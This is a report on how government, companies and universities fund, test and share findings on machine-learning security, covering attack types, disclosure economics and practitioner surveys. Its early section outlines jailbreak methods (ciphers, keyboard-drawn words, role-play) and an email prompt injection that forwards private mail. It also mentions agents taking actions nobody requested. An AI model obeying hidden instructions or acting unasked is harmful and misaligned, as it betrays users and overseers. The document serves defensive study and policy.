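# Public-private and academic collaboration on the security of machine learning: who funds, tests and shares findings

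## How machine-learning systems are attacked, and what government, companies and universities can each do

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately manipulate machine-learning systems and how to defend against this. A machine-learning model gets its behavior from training, in which an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers (the model's parameters, or weights) until the outputs fit a large body of examples. An attacker can tamper with those examples, with the inputs that the finished model receives, or with the documents and tools connected to it. Government agencies, companies and universities all work to find and repair such weaknesses, and each has something the others need.

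The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of these attacks. The latest final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). A draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Hamin, Vassilev, Oprea and two others (2026), is open for public comment until December 18, 2026. The draft concentrates on agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps, such as browsing or running code. NIST (2026) has also added a separate index of attacks on agents.

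### Evasion, poisoning, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who defeated a road-sign recognition system by putting black and white stickers on signs, and others who printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade face recognition or be identified as someone else. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which small changes to the input push the output furthest toward the wrong answer. An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the results has to search by trial, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 attempts. Attackers can also work out the alteration on a substitute model and use it against the target, since different models often share weaknesses. Real criminals tend to use cruder methods. When researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial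 phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 that had been disguised, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants data in a model's training set so that the model later misbehaves. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a trigger the attacker chooses. For example, an image classifier might work normally until a small white square appears in the corner of a picture. Developers of large models collect text and images from the web, and some public datasets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy a lapsed address on such a list and put new content there, which the next developer to download the dataset will train on. One inexpensive remedy requires the dataset's publisher to post a digital fingerprint of each item and the developer to check the download against it.

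A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer tried to prevent through training or filtering. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, but this training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can process. It may not cover a request written in a simple cipher, or in a language that few of the refusal examples used, even though the model can process it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a chatbot that rejected a forbidden word in plain English but complied when the user drew the word using keyboard characters. Other jailbreaks set the model's tendency to follow instructions against its tendency to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character who never refuses.

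In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them against the wishes of the user, who is usually the victim. (NIST calls this indirect prompt injection; its broader term also covers instructions that a user types.) The attack works because language models receive instructions and data as a single stream of text. For example, a stranger could send a message containing instructions to someone whose email program has a built-in assistant. When the assistant reads the message, it could forward private mail to the stranger or send the same message to everyone in the address book. Agents increase the risk because an attacker who hijacks one may be able to run code on the user's machine.

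### How these flaws differ from software bugs

Engineers can trace a typical software bug to a specific place in the code. If a program copies a customer's name into a space too short to hold it, for example, an engineer can find the line responsible, add a length check, and run a test that failed before the change and passes after it. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the report of a workshop that Georgetown and Stanford convened in 2022, describes several ways in which flaws in AI models differ from such bugs.

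A flaw in a machine-learning model comes from how the training data and training algorithm interact, so there is no faulty line of code to find. Developers can seldom predict the flaw before training the model, and they cannot test every input afterwards. Fixing it may require retraining, which is expensive and sometimes makes the model perform worse on legitimate inputs, and some flaws cannot feasibly be fixed.

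Flaws can also be hard to reproduce. Some companies retrain their models continually on new data, and others run many locally adapted copies of a central model, so an attack or a fix that works on one version may fail on another. Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, so the same jailbreak can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A useful report therefore has to give the model version and a success rate as well as the steps.

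It is also unclear what counts as a flaw in a machine-learning system, whereas a buffer overflow in conventional software clearly is one. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person who wears sunglasses to make it harder for a face-recognition system to identify them. This could be an attack, or something the designers should have expected.

A fix can leave the underlying weakness in place, as it did in the chatbot whose filter blocked the plain word but accepted the drawn one. Backdoors can also persist when a later developer adapts a poisoned model to a new purpose or gives it further safety training. Defenses against evasion have a discouraging record. Vassilev and colleagues describe one team that bypassed ten published methods for detecting manipulated inputs and another that defeated 13 published defenses by designing a new attack for each. A few approaches have held up better,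 notably training a model on manipulated examples with their correct labels, but that usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Nobody has proved that the learning algorithms in wide use are secure under stated conditions, as cryptographers often can for their schemes. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports monitoring and updating AI systems continuously.

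The contrast is easy to overstate, because conventional security also has long-lived flaws that nobody can patch, as *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) points out, although most can be fixed with small changes to the code. The participants in the 2022 workshop did not think the differences large enough to justify separate procedures for AI. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies on flaw reports, found that 82% of vendors had no policy specific to AI. This suggests that most vendors agree, but only weakly, since they may not have considered the question, and the study also found vendors that explicitly excluded jailbreaks. The existing channels can probably carry a report of an AI flaw from the finder to the developer. They are less well suited to a flaw that the developer can reduce but not fully remove, because coordinated disclosure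 (telling those who can fix a flaw first, and publishing after an agreed time) assumes that a fix will arrive.

### Funding, testing, sharing and training

Discussions of "collaboration" on AI security tend to run together four jobs that different people may do best.

Funders pay for researchers' salaries and computing time, and on a hard problem they may have to do so for years before anyone has a usable defense. They also have some say over which problems researchers take up and whether they may publish.

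Testing means attacking particular systems to find out how they fail, and is usually called red teaming when the tester has the owner's permission. How much a test can establish depends heavily on the tester's access. A tester with the full parameters and design of a model can simulate the worst-case attacker, which Vassilev and colleagues give as the main reason for studying attacks that assume such access. A tester with an ordinary user account learns what an outsider could do with the same time and skill, and may well miss flaws that a more patient attacker would find. Either result can go out of date when the developer changes the model or somebody invents a new attack.

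The company that first learns of a security problem is often only one of several that need to know. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on a competitor's, and a poisoned dataset can reach every developer who downloads it. But a full description of the problem also helps attackers, particularly when no complete fix exists, so much of the difficulty in sharing findings is deciding whom to tell, what to tell them and when.

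Musser and colleagues warn that assessing AI flaws takes different expertise from that of ordinary cybersecurity staff, and that organizations should not hand the work to existing security teams without giving them more training and resources. Machine-learning engineers, in turn, may know little about how attackers behave.

One institution can do several of these jobs, but doing one doesn't mean it will do the others. For example, a company may test its model thoroughly without sharing the results, and a university may train excellent graduates who have never examined the internals of a commercial system.

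### What each party has and lacks

| Party | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | The models, computing power, logs of real use and attempted attacks, and the ability to change the product | Distance from the result: a bad finding can delay a release or drive off customers |
| Universities | Time for slow problems, independence, and students | Access to the inside of commercial models and to usage logs; large-scale computing power |
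| Governments | Money, legal power, and secret information about threats | Specialists in sufficient numbers |
| Nonprofits and security firms | Practical skill in attack and defense, and contact with many organizations | Access except by invitation, and often steady funding; firms also have clients to please |

The row for companies combines two groups with different abilities. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, hold the parameters and can retrain the models. A bank or hospital that builds a service on another company's model may have the best record of attacks on that service but cannot change the underlying model. The developer has to make any repair to the model, but depends on the bank or hospital for evidence of the attacks.

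Limited access to commercial systems is only a partial obstacle for university researchers. Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, and academics can study these models as closely as they like. The attack methods they find sometimes also work on closed commercial models. But researchers cannot learn from this work what filters and monitoring a company has put around its own product, or how often real attackers get through.

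Two US agencies are particularly important funders. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a main public funder of university computer science. In *Super Intelligence*, it describes itself as a major federal funder of AI research and lists building the workforce among its purposes. DARPA is the US defense department's agency for high-risk research.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests AI models and funds research. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, which in January described the center's task as facilitating testing and collaborative research on commercial AI systems (NIST, 2026). In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026), and by October CAISI was signing documents as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards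 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI also illustrates the shortage of specialists. In November ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), called it "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, however, the center released draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how far AI increases what people can do, though this covers methods rather than test results. ABC News also reported that the center's staff were answering to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. A government tester has no product to sell, but it does have political superiors, so its findings are not necessarily neutral.

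Agencies with few specialists can do more by working together. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) was written jointly by NIST's CAISI, the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. Its ten practices cover what companies should do when an agent under training or evaluation takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and include notifying the government and sharing information publicly. All ten are voluntary, so they do not rely on the government's legal powers.

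The fourth group, nonprofits and security firms, is easy to overlook because they own few of the leading models and control little of the public money. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. One of the cases that Vassilev and colleagues draw from it came from Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, which reported evasion attacks on a machine-learning detector. The detector looks for the traffic that attackers use to control infected computers.

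## Economic theory: why security research and findings are undersupplied

Companies own most of the leading models and lose money when attackers succeed, so they have a reason to pay for security research. But economists have argued since about 1960 that companies will pay for less research than is worth doing, and later work extends the argument to sharing the results. Most of this theory predates modern AI, and some of its assumptions fit AI badly.

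### Research as a public good

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its producer cannot easily withhold from people who have not paid. Street lighting is a common example, and knowledge is nearly a public good too. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gave three reasons why private companies invest too little in producing knowledge.

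One reason companies underinvest in research is risk. A company cannot know what its research will yield, and it cannot insure against failure, because insurance would weaken the incentive to succeed. A large corporation can spread the risk over many projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution. The company also captures only part of the value of its research, because rivals can copy a result cheaply, learn from seeing it in use, or hire the people who produced it. Finally, a discovery costs the same to make however many people use it. Once it exists, society gains most if everyone can use it free, but then the discoverer earns nothing from it.

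Information is also hard to sell because buyers cannot judge its value before seeing it and have no need to pay once they have seen it. Anyone trying to sell a newly found jailbreak faces this problem.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, because its results serve mainly as inputs to further research. An explanation of why a whole class of defenses fails, for example, could help every AI developer but would give whoever paid for it little to sell. Richard Nelson had made a similar argument about basic research in 1959, and added that universities and public laboratories generally suit it better than company laboratories because they are more likely to publish everything. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006), he stood by most of this but dropped the assumption that basic researchers take little interest in applications.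 He placed computer science among the fields where researchers seek deep understanding in order to solve practical problems. If that is right, AI security does not divide neatly into basic work for governments and applied work for companies.

Arrow concluded that government, or some other body that does not depend on profit, should finance research, but he saw two difficulties. Nobody knows how much to spend, and the best guide he could suggest was the average return on past research. Contracts that reimburse a researcher's costs whatever the result also give little incentive to be efficient, although the hope of winning the next contract helps. He cited the economist Charles Hitch, who thought that governments were biased against risky projects. A public agency could therefore underfund risky research, as private firms do.

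### Ten companies and one flaw

Suppose ten companies each expect to lose $1 million to the same flaw, and finding the flaw and a remedy would cost $3 million. No company will pay for this alone, because it would be spending $3 million to save $1 million. If all ten split the bill, each pays $300,000 to save $1 million, and the group gains a net $7 million.

Any one of them would do better still by staying out. If the other nine went ahead, they would pay about $333,000 each, and the tenth would save its $1 million without paying anything, which economists call free riding. Four companies could cover the cost at $750,000 each and still profit, so as many as six could hope to ride free. The project could still go ahead. If exactly four companies are willing, each knows that if it withdrew, the other three would have to pay $1 million each to save $1 million each, which would probably end the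 project. But the ten still have to settle which four will pay, and each has a reason to hold out.

The result depends on how evenly the companies share the losses. If one company stood to lose more than $3 million, it would pay for the whole search, and the other nine would benefit. That may happen fairly often in AI, where a few developers serve many customers. Uncertainty makes the search less attractive, because a search with less than a 30% chance of success is not worth $3 million even to all ten companies together. That chance may be impossible to estimate. Nelson argues that people often cannot imagine the path their research will take, much less put a probability on it.

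The example also assumes that all ten companies can use the remedy. This assumption fits AI badly, because companies that build on another company's model must wait for the model's developer to act.

### Why companies keep findings to themselves

Once a company has found a flaw, it must decide whether to tell others. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled this choice for two companies that care only about their average costs. Each chooses an amount *x* to spend on security and suffers a fixed loss *L* if attackers get in. The probability of a breach, *P*, falls as the company spends more, though each dollar helps less than the one before. It also falls with the part of the other company's effort that reaches it. If company 2 shares a fraction θ₂ of its security information, company 1 chooses its spending to minimize its expected total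 cost:

*P*(*x*₁, θ₂*x*₂) × *L*₁ + *x*₁

It stops when one more dollar of spending would reduce expected losses by exactly one dollar.

Suppose first that an outside body sets and enforces the amount of sharing, and that a dollar's worth of shared information protects a company as well as a dollar of its own spending. Two identical companies would each spend $9 million without sharing. If each shares half of what it learns, then by the model's formula each spends $6 million and receives the equivalent of $3 million from the other. Both are just as secure as before and spend a third less.

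Security can rise or fall under other assumptions about how the two kinds of protection combine. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the company cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%, but its total expected cost still falls. A government that promotes sharing to prevent breaches could therefore end up mainly saving companies money.

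Companies free ride in two ways. First, each company ignores the benefit that its spending brings to the other, so both would gain overall if either spent a little more. Second, Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither company will share anything when both can choose how much to share. Sharing has no direct cost in this model, but a company that shares more leads its partner to spend less, which leaves the partner with less to share in return. This penalty disappears if the partner was sharing nothing anyway, so the prediction that neither will share is rather fragile.

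Gordon and colleagues propose that a coordinating body charge each of two companies for the other's actual losses and pay it a fixed sum, equal to the losses expected if both behaved ideally. The payments would cancel out on average, and each company would want to share everything. But the body would need to know what a breach costs each company and how security spending changes the risk, and such figures are scarce for attacks on AI. Gordon and colleagues also mention subsidies, government-backed insurance and regulation, and warn that a badly designed incentive could encourage breaches.

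The model assumes a fixed loss, which fits AI poorly because what happens to one developer affects the others. Jailbreaks can carry over between AI models, so a warning can be very valuable to a competitor. A public failure may also send customers to that competitor, giving it a reason not to disclose flaws it knows about. Gordon and colleagues recognized this second effect but left it out to concentrate on less obvious barriers.

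*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two competing companies that sell similar products. The companies first decide how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. A company that shares can lose customers if news of its weaknesses leaks, but sharing can also raise demand, because customers have more confidence in companies that cooperate on security.

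In this model, when one company shares or invests more, the other does more of both, provided that security investment does not take too many customers from the competitor. Larger companies gain more from sharing because the benefit applies to more sales. Sharing is also more profitable when the products are close substitutes. Companies selling near-identical products tend to undercut each other. If one of them shares its findings, demand for the other's product rises, the other raises its price, and the first can then raise its own. Part of the incentive to share therefore comes from charging customers higher prices. Gal-Or and Ghose still find that sharing makes society better off, and that companies left to themselves share too little. They recommend that government encourage cooperation on security but forbid the members of a sharing body to agree on prices.

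These results hold only if customers notice and reward cooperation. If sharing lowers demand, neither company shares anything. Many buyers of AI services probably don't know which developers exchange findings, so the reward may be small. Companies also have less incentive to share when security costs grow with sales, because shared findings then lower the competitor's cost per sale and let it cut prices. Some AI safeguards have costs of this kind, such as a filter that the developer runs on every request.

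### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Arrow's reasoning implies that knowledge, once produced, should go to everyone free of charge. With a security flaw, "everyone" includes attackers.

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, analyze the protected period that a software vendor gets to prepare a patch before a flaw becomes public. The length of this period affects how fast the vendor works and how good the patch is, so a public coordinator can influence both by setting a deadline. A deadline is useful because the vendor pays for the patch while its customers bear much of the harm from delay. A deadline achieves less for AI flaws that have no complete fix.

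Even a good patch protects only the users who install it, while the announcement helps attackers work out what the flaw was, as *Network Security* points out. A second example shows the trade-off. Suppose that each operator of a system expects to lose $1 million while a flaw stays secret. Publication cuts the expected loss to $0.2 million for operators who can fix the flaw and raises it to $2 million for those who cannot. If *f* is the fraction who can fix it, the average loss after publication is

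0.2*f* + 2(1 − *f*) = 2 − 1.8*f* million dollars.

This is below $1 million only if *f* is greater than 5/9, or about 56%. With ten operators, at least six must be able to fix the flaw. If exactly six can, they save $4.8 million in total and the other four lose an extra $4 million, so the group gains overall but those four would have good reason to object.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If the remedy is only partial and cuts the loss to $0.6 million, more than five in seven operators must be able to apply it. If attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, so that secrecy already costs each operator $1.5 million, the share of operators with the full fix need only exceed five in 18. Attackers' ability to find flaws also matters in the model in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, where disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown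 flaws cheaply.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the considerations behind such numbers. In their account, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The attackers it helps most are those who can apply a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. How much it helps defenders depends on whether it brings more people to work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

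Ordinary software does well on these tests because vendors can often write a complete patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Door locks do badly because their flaws can be much harder to fix. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

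Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were writing mainly about people misusing AI, such as criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This fraud exploits people's trust in a familiar voice, which engineers cannot patch. Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion therefore does not apply directly to flaws in AI systems, although the questions they raise are still relevant.

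For a jailbreak, those questions have mixed answers. A published jailbreak helps even unskilled attackers, because almost anyone can paste it in. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can change it for all users at once. If people have downloaded the model, each of them has to update their own copy, and some never will. In both cases the fix may be only partial. A single disclosure deadline for all AI flaws would therefore be hard to justify.

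### The case for relying on the market

These models show that private incentives fall short of the benefit to society, but not by how much. Liability, demanding customers and bug bounties (rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws) may close much of the gap without public money.

Suppose the flaw in the ten-company example is in one developer's model, and courts would make the developer pay its ten customers' losses. The developer then faces $10 million in claims and has a financial reason to spend $3 million on the search. A large customer could create a similar incentive by writing security terms into its contract. In either case, the customer must show that a flaw caused the loss, which may be difficult when AI flaws are hard to reproduce and even to define.

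Bounties avoid Arrow's difficulty with selling information, because the company can announce the price in advance and pay after checking the report. They also leave the risk of failure with the searchers. But a company has no reason to offer more than the flaw would cost it. In the ten-company example, that limits each company's bounty to $1 million, while the search costs $3 million. Bounties are also better suited to finding particular flaws than to funding years of work on a general defense.

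*Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compares a public coordinator with a private market for reports of software flaws. The coordinator, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), takes reports from volunteers and warns all users. Private firms such as iDefense pay for reports and pass them to their clients. Payment may bring in more reports, but users who are not clients get no warning. Arrow expected this kind of underuse whenever owners charge for knowledge.

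Some critics object to public funding itself. The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, traces US government support for science to war, and says that Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, argued for peacetime funding because he feared losing his corps of scientists. Even if that was his motive, the funding could still be worthwhile. A more serious objection is that public money replaces private money. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) quotes the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as saying that government "crowds out private-sector investment", and replies that public research makes companies' own research more productive. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Science Funding Contrarian* gives the example of drug companies, which develop nearly all modern medicines with private money but rely heavily on publicly funded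 biology. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of computing research, acknowledges serious theoretical objections to subsidies but finds that the evidence still favors them.

*R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much* puts US private R&D spending at $463 billion a year, compared with $138 billion of public money, so companies do a great deal of R&D even though others can free-ride on the results. Clancy, in *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, estimates that each dollar of R&D spending, public or private, returns about $5.50 in economic output. That suggests that society could profitably do more, but these figures cover every field, and the next dollar spent on AI security could return much more or much less than the average.

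Whether a grant adds anything depends on what companies would have done without it. If one of the ten companies stood to lose $4 million, it would pay for the search on its own, and a $3 million grant would only save it money. If each stood to lose $1 million and they could not agree to share the cost, the same grant would prevent $10 million in losses. A developer would probably repair its own filter without a grant. Research into why models follow instructions hidden in documents is closer to the second case, because every developer has the problem and none could keep the answer to itself for long.

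## Surveys and expert workshops: what practitioners say is missing

Economic theory predicts that companies will underinvest in AI security, and researchers have tested this partly by asking practitioners what they do. The two most detailed surveys predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they mainly cover systems that sort or score things, such as spam filters and fraud detectors.

### Two early surveys

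For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organizations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each organization they sought out the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person.

All 28 organizations said AI security mattered to their business, but only three of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they were securing their machine-learning systems. The other 22 said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. (The paper's introduction gives the number lacking tools as 25 of 28, which does not match its results.) Five organizations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst worried mainly about phishing and malware, and said attacks on machine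 learning looked "futuristic".

Ten organizations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and six said theft of the model. Only two chose evasion, the attack that academics have studied most. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that organizations chose poisoning because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users, who taught it to post racist messages.

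Many security analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted attack, because large companies had released them. Ten organizations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to make it robust. These companies seem to have misunderstood who was doing the security work. The result resembles free riding, but economic models of free riding assume that companies know the risks and choose to leave the cost to others. If misunderstanding is the main cause, clear information from providers might help more than a subsidy.

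The sample left out startups and leaned toward fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. Organizations in these fields probably think about security more than most, so the average company may have been even less prepared.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also listed resources that defenders of machine learning lacked but defenders of ordinary software had, including a shared catalog of attacks and a system for numbering and scoring flaws. MITRE's ATLAS now provides the catalog. Numbering was slower to start, and in September 2022 Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry in the US government's vulnerability database for a flaw in a machine-learning model. The model was a spam filter that attackers could copy to get past it.

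*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners from at least 26 countries. The anonymous questionnaire asked whether they had seen someone get around one of their AI systems, how likely they thought an attack was, and how relevant they found particular attacks. It also included a made-up attack to check whether respondents would call any attack relevant. Respondents rated it much less relevant than the real attacks, although some still reported high concern about it.

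Twenty-four people (17.3%) said they had seen an AI system circumvented, but their descriptions suggest that attacks on the models themselves were much rarer:

| What the 24 respondents described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Conventional attacks, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

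Two of the three evasion reports concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The clearest poisoning case came from inside the supply chain. A partner company's employees who labeled training data feared that automation would replace them, and they stalled or sabotaged the work.

About half the respondents thought an attack was unlikely in the next 12 months, and 17.2% thought it was likely. The most common reason respondents gave for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach their training data. One weakness in that reasoning is that the data labelers had legitimate access.

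Organizations that had seen more circumventions also had more defenses. Grosse and colleagues treat this experience as a predictor of defenses, but the causation could be reversed, because a company that monitors its systems closely will notice more attacks.

Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers through their own contacts and then by messaging members of online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Nine people saw the questionnaire but declined because they knew too little or thought the subject irrelevant to them, and one declined for reasons of confidentiality. These two motives bias the result in opposite directions. If people who had seen a circumvention were twice as likely to respond as others, the true share who had seen one would be about 9%, but if secrecy made them half as likely, it would be about 29%. Nobody knows which estimate is closer.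 Such a survey can show that an attack has happened and how practitioners reason about it, but it can't reliably measure how often attacks occur, especially since people can't report attacks they didn't notice.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys are either small or less specific. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 37% of organizations said they had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. This doesn't necessarily show progress from three in 25, because the questions differ. A company that checks where a chatbot vendor stores its data could answer yes to the Forum without ever testing whether the chatbot follows instructions hidden in a document.

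*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) draws on interviews with 15 people in industry. Some felt that security was not keeping up with the technology. Participants also objected to using ISO 27001, a widely used information-security standard, for AI, because it assesses a system at one point in time. They could not assure their own clients that their AI was secure, because their vendors had given them no such assurance. In 2020, by contrast, some companies had assumed that providers took care of security.

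Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. People with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, and the link was statistically significant. The link between concern and a background in machine learning was not significant. The researchers conclude that engineers need more security education. They may be right, but the result for work experience in machine learning only just missed significance (*p* = 0.056), and ten of the 12 had such experience, which left two people for comparison.

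### The 2022 Georgetown–Stanford workshop

The July 2022 workshop that Musser and colleagues reported on included groups that are rarely surveyed together: security staff and red teamers from industry, academics who study attacks on models, lawyers, and officials who oversee AI. Participants came from Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta, Twitter, MITRE and the Defense Department, among others. Siva Kumar helped organize the workshop, so its agreement with the 2020 interviews is not fully independent confirmation. A majority of participants supported the recommendations, which fell into four groups.

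On **cybersecurity practice**, the workshop's report recommended that organizations manage security risks throughout an AI system's life, try extending existing procedures to AI flaws, and learn from researchers who study bias in algorithms. NIST published a general framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, before the report came out, but it had already been drafting the framework, so the publication can't be attributed to the workshop. The framework is voluntary, and its existence does not show how many companies follow it.

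Workshop participants from industry and government said they would benefit from regular exchanges about attacks but had no trusted forum for them. Some thought AI flaws attract so much publicity that companies may prefer not to look for them. The workshop recommended arrangements for sharing information, attention to security from the start of development, and openness with people whose loans, jobs or medical care depend on an AI system. Participants disagreed about how open to be, and many stressed that openness should not mean publishing every flaw.

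Workshop participants also disagreed about what to do when a flaw has no fix. One argued for more secrecy, because publication would expose users who cannot protect themselves. Another argued for less, because secrecy is usually meant to give the vendor time to write a patch, and users who know about a flaw can at least take precautions. Both arguments are sound. The choice between them depends on how many users can act on a warning, and no figures on that were available at the workshop.

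On **law**, workshop participants asked US agencies to explain how their cybersecurity rules apply to AI and to set minimum standards. They advised against changing the anti-hacking laws. The main federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, largely concerns unauthorized access to a computer, whereas someone attacking a model may be using an ordinary account. But participants thought a new offense of "AI hacking" would probably be too broad. Outside researchers who fear lawsuits would share that concern. Guidance has improved since then. For example, NIST's draft taxonomy, released in November, covers attacks on agents and ways to reduce the damage. But NIST sets standards and does not enforce them, so companies cannot learn from its documents what a regulator will require.

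On **research**, workshop participants wanted closer work between academics and security practitioners, more public money for AI security, and government test beds or audits. They particularly favored funding open-source defensive tools. One participant observed that a developer can add a model to a product in two lines of code but may need hundreds to defend it. Governments have probably done most about testing, since CAISI and UK AISI, neither of which existed in 2022, now test AI models. This differs slightly from the workshop's proposal, which was for agencies to choose a few high-risk uses of AI and build tools that any vendor could use to check its own product.

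In January 2026, CAISI asked the public how to secure agents, and two US bodies that represent computing researchers, the Computing Research Association and its Computing Community Consortium, replied jointly. Their reply, summarized by Mackoul (2026) in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, called for stronger connections between researchers and security practitioners in industry, and for incentives to build security in from the start, much as the 2022 workshop had.

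Other parts of the reply cover problems that agents have made more pressing. One is how to give an agent a user's credentials, such as passwords, without giving it too much power. Another is how to stop a compromised agent from corrupting the decisions of others that rely on it. The two bodies also wanted NIST to spell out what "human-in-the-loop" means in practice and proposed research into how well agents can police one another.

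### The National Academies workshops of 2018 and 2026

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held workshops in December 2018 and April 2026. The workshops had different purposes, but comparing them shows what changed in between.

The 2018 meeting was held in Berkeley for the US intelligence agencies, according to its National Academies proceedings, *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation* (Casola and Ali, 2019). The agencies wanted to know whether they could trust machine-produced analysis and whether an adversary could corrupt it by manipulating the data. Much of the discussion was about fake images and videos. The proceedings name the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as the funder, but NSF's repository record for them lists NSF as the sponsor, so both may have contributed.

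Speakers named the advances they expected within three to five years and within five to ten. In the shorter period, Anish Athalye, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected more realistic attacks by malicious people, better evaluation of defenses and some defenses with mathematical guarantees. Josyula Rao of IBM expected methods for developing provable security in the longer period, from 2023 to 2028. Widely used learning algorithms still have no proof of security. Athalye's longer-term list included defining what counts as an adversarial example (an input altered for evasion) and what a machine-learning system is supposed to do.

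A National Academies workshop in April 2026 also addressed definitions. Its program, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), lists a first panel on what "AI security" includes and how it differs from cybersecurity and AI safety, followed by sessions on likely attackers, the use of established security principles, agents, and evaluation methods. The National Science Foundation requested the workshop to set research priorities, and its award record, *EAGER*, shows a $250,000 grant for the workshop and a follow-up paper.

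The 2026 speakers included more people who build or attack commercial systems, with several from Microsoft and others from Meta, NVIDIA, Qualcomm and the red-teaming firm Dreadnode. None of the listed speakers worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the panels lacked people with inside knowledge of some of the most widely used models. Staff from those companies may have joined the open discussions.

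The paper was meant to identify gaps in knowledge and promising directions for research. The project page for the National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as in progress on August 20, 2026, 11 days before the grant was due to end, and it does not appear to have come out since. It is separate from the Academies' June report on AI and cybersecurity, which Galvin (2026), in *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks*, describes as dealing with the threats that AI poses to computer systems generally.

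*AI Security Priorities* came out in July. The AI security company Irregular says in *Introducing AI Security Priorities* that it wrote the document with the research organization RAND and others, after consulting more than 20 experts from frontier AI companies, other parts of industry, government and universities. Coordination between public and private bodies is one of the document's four themes.

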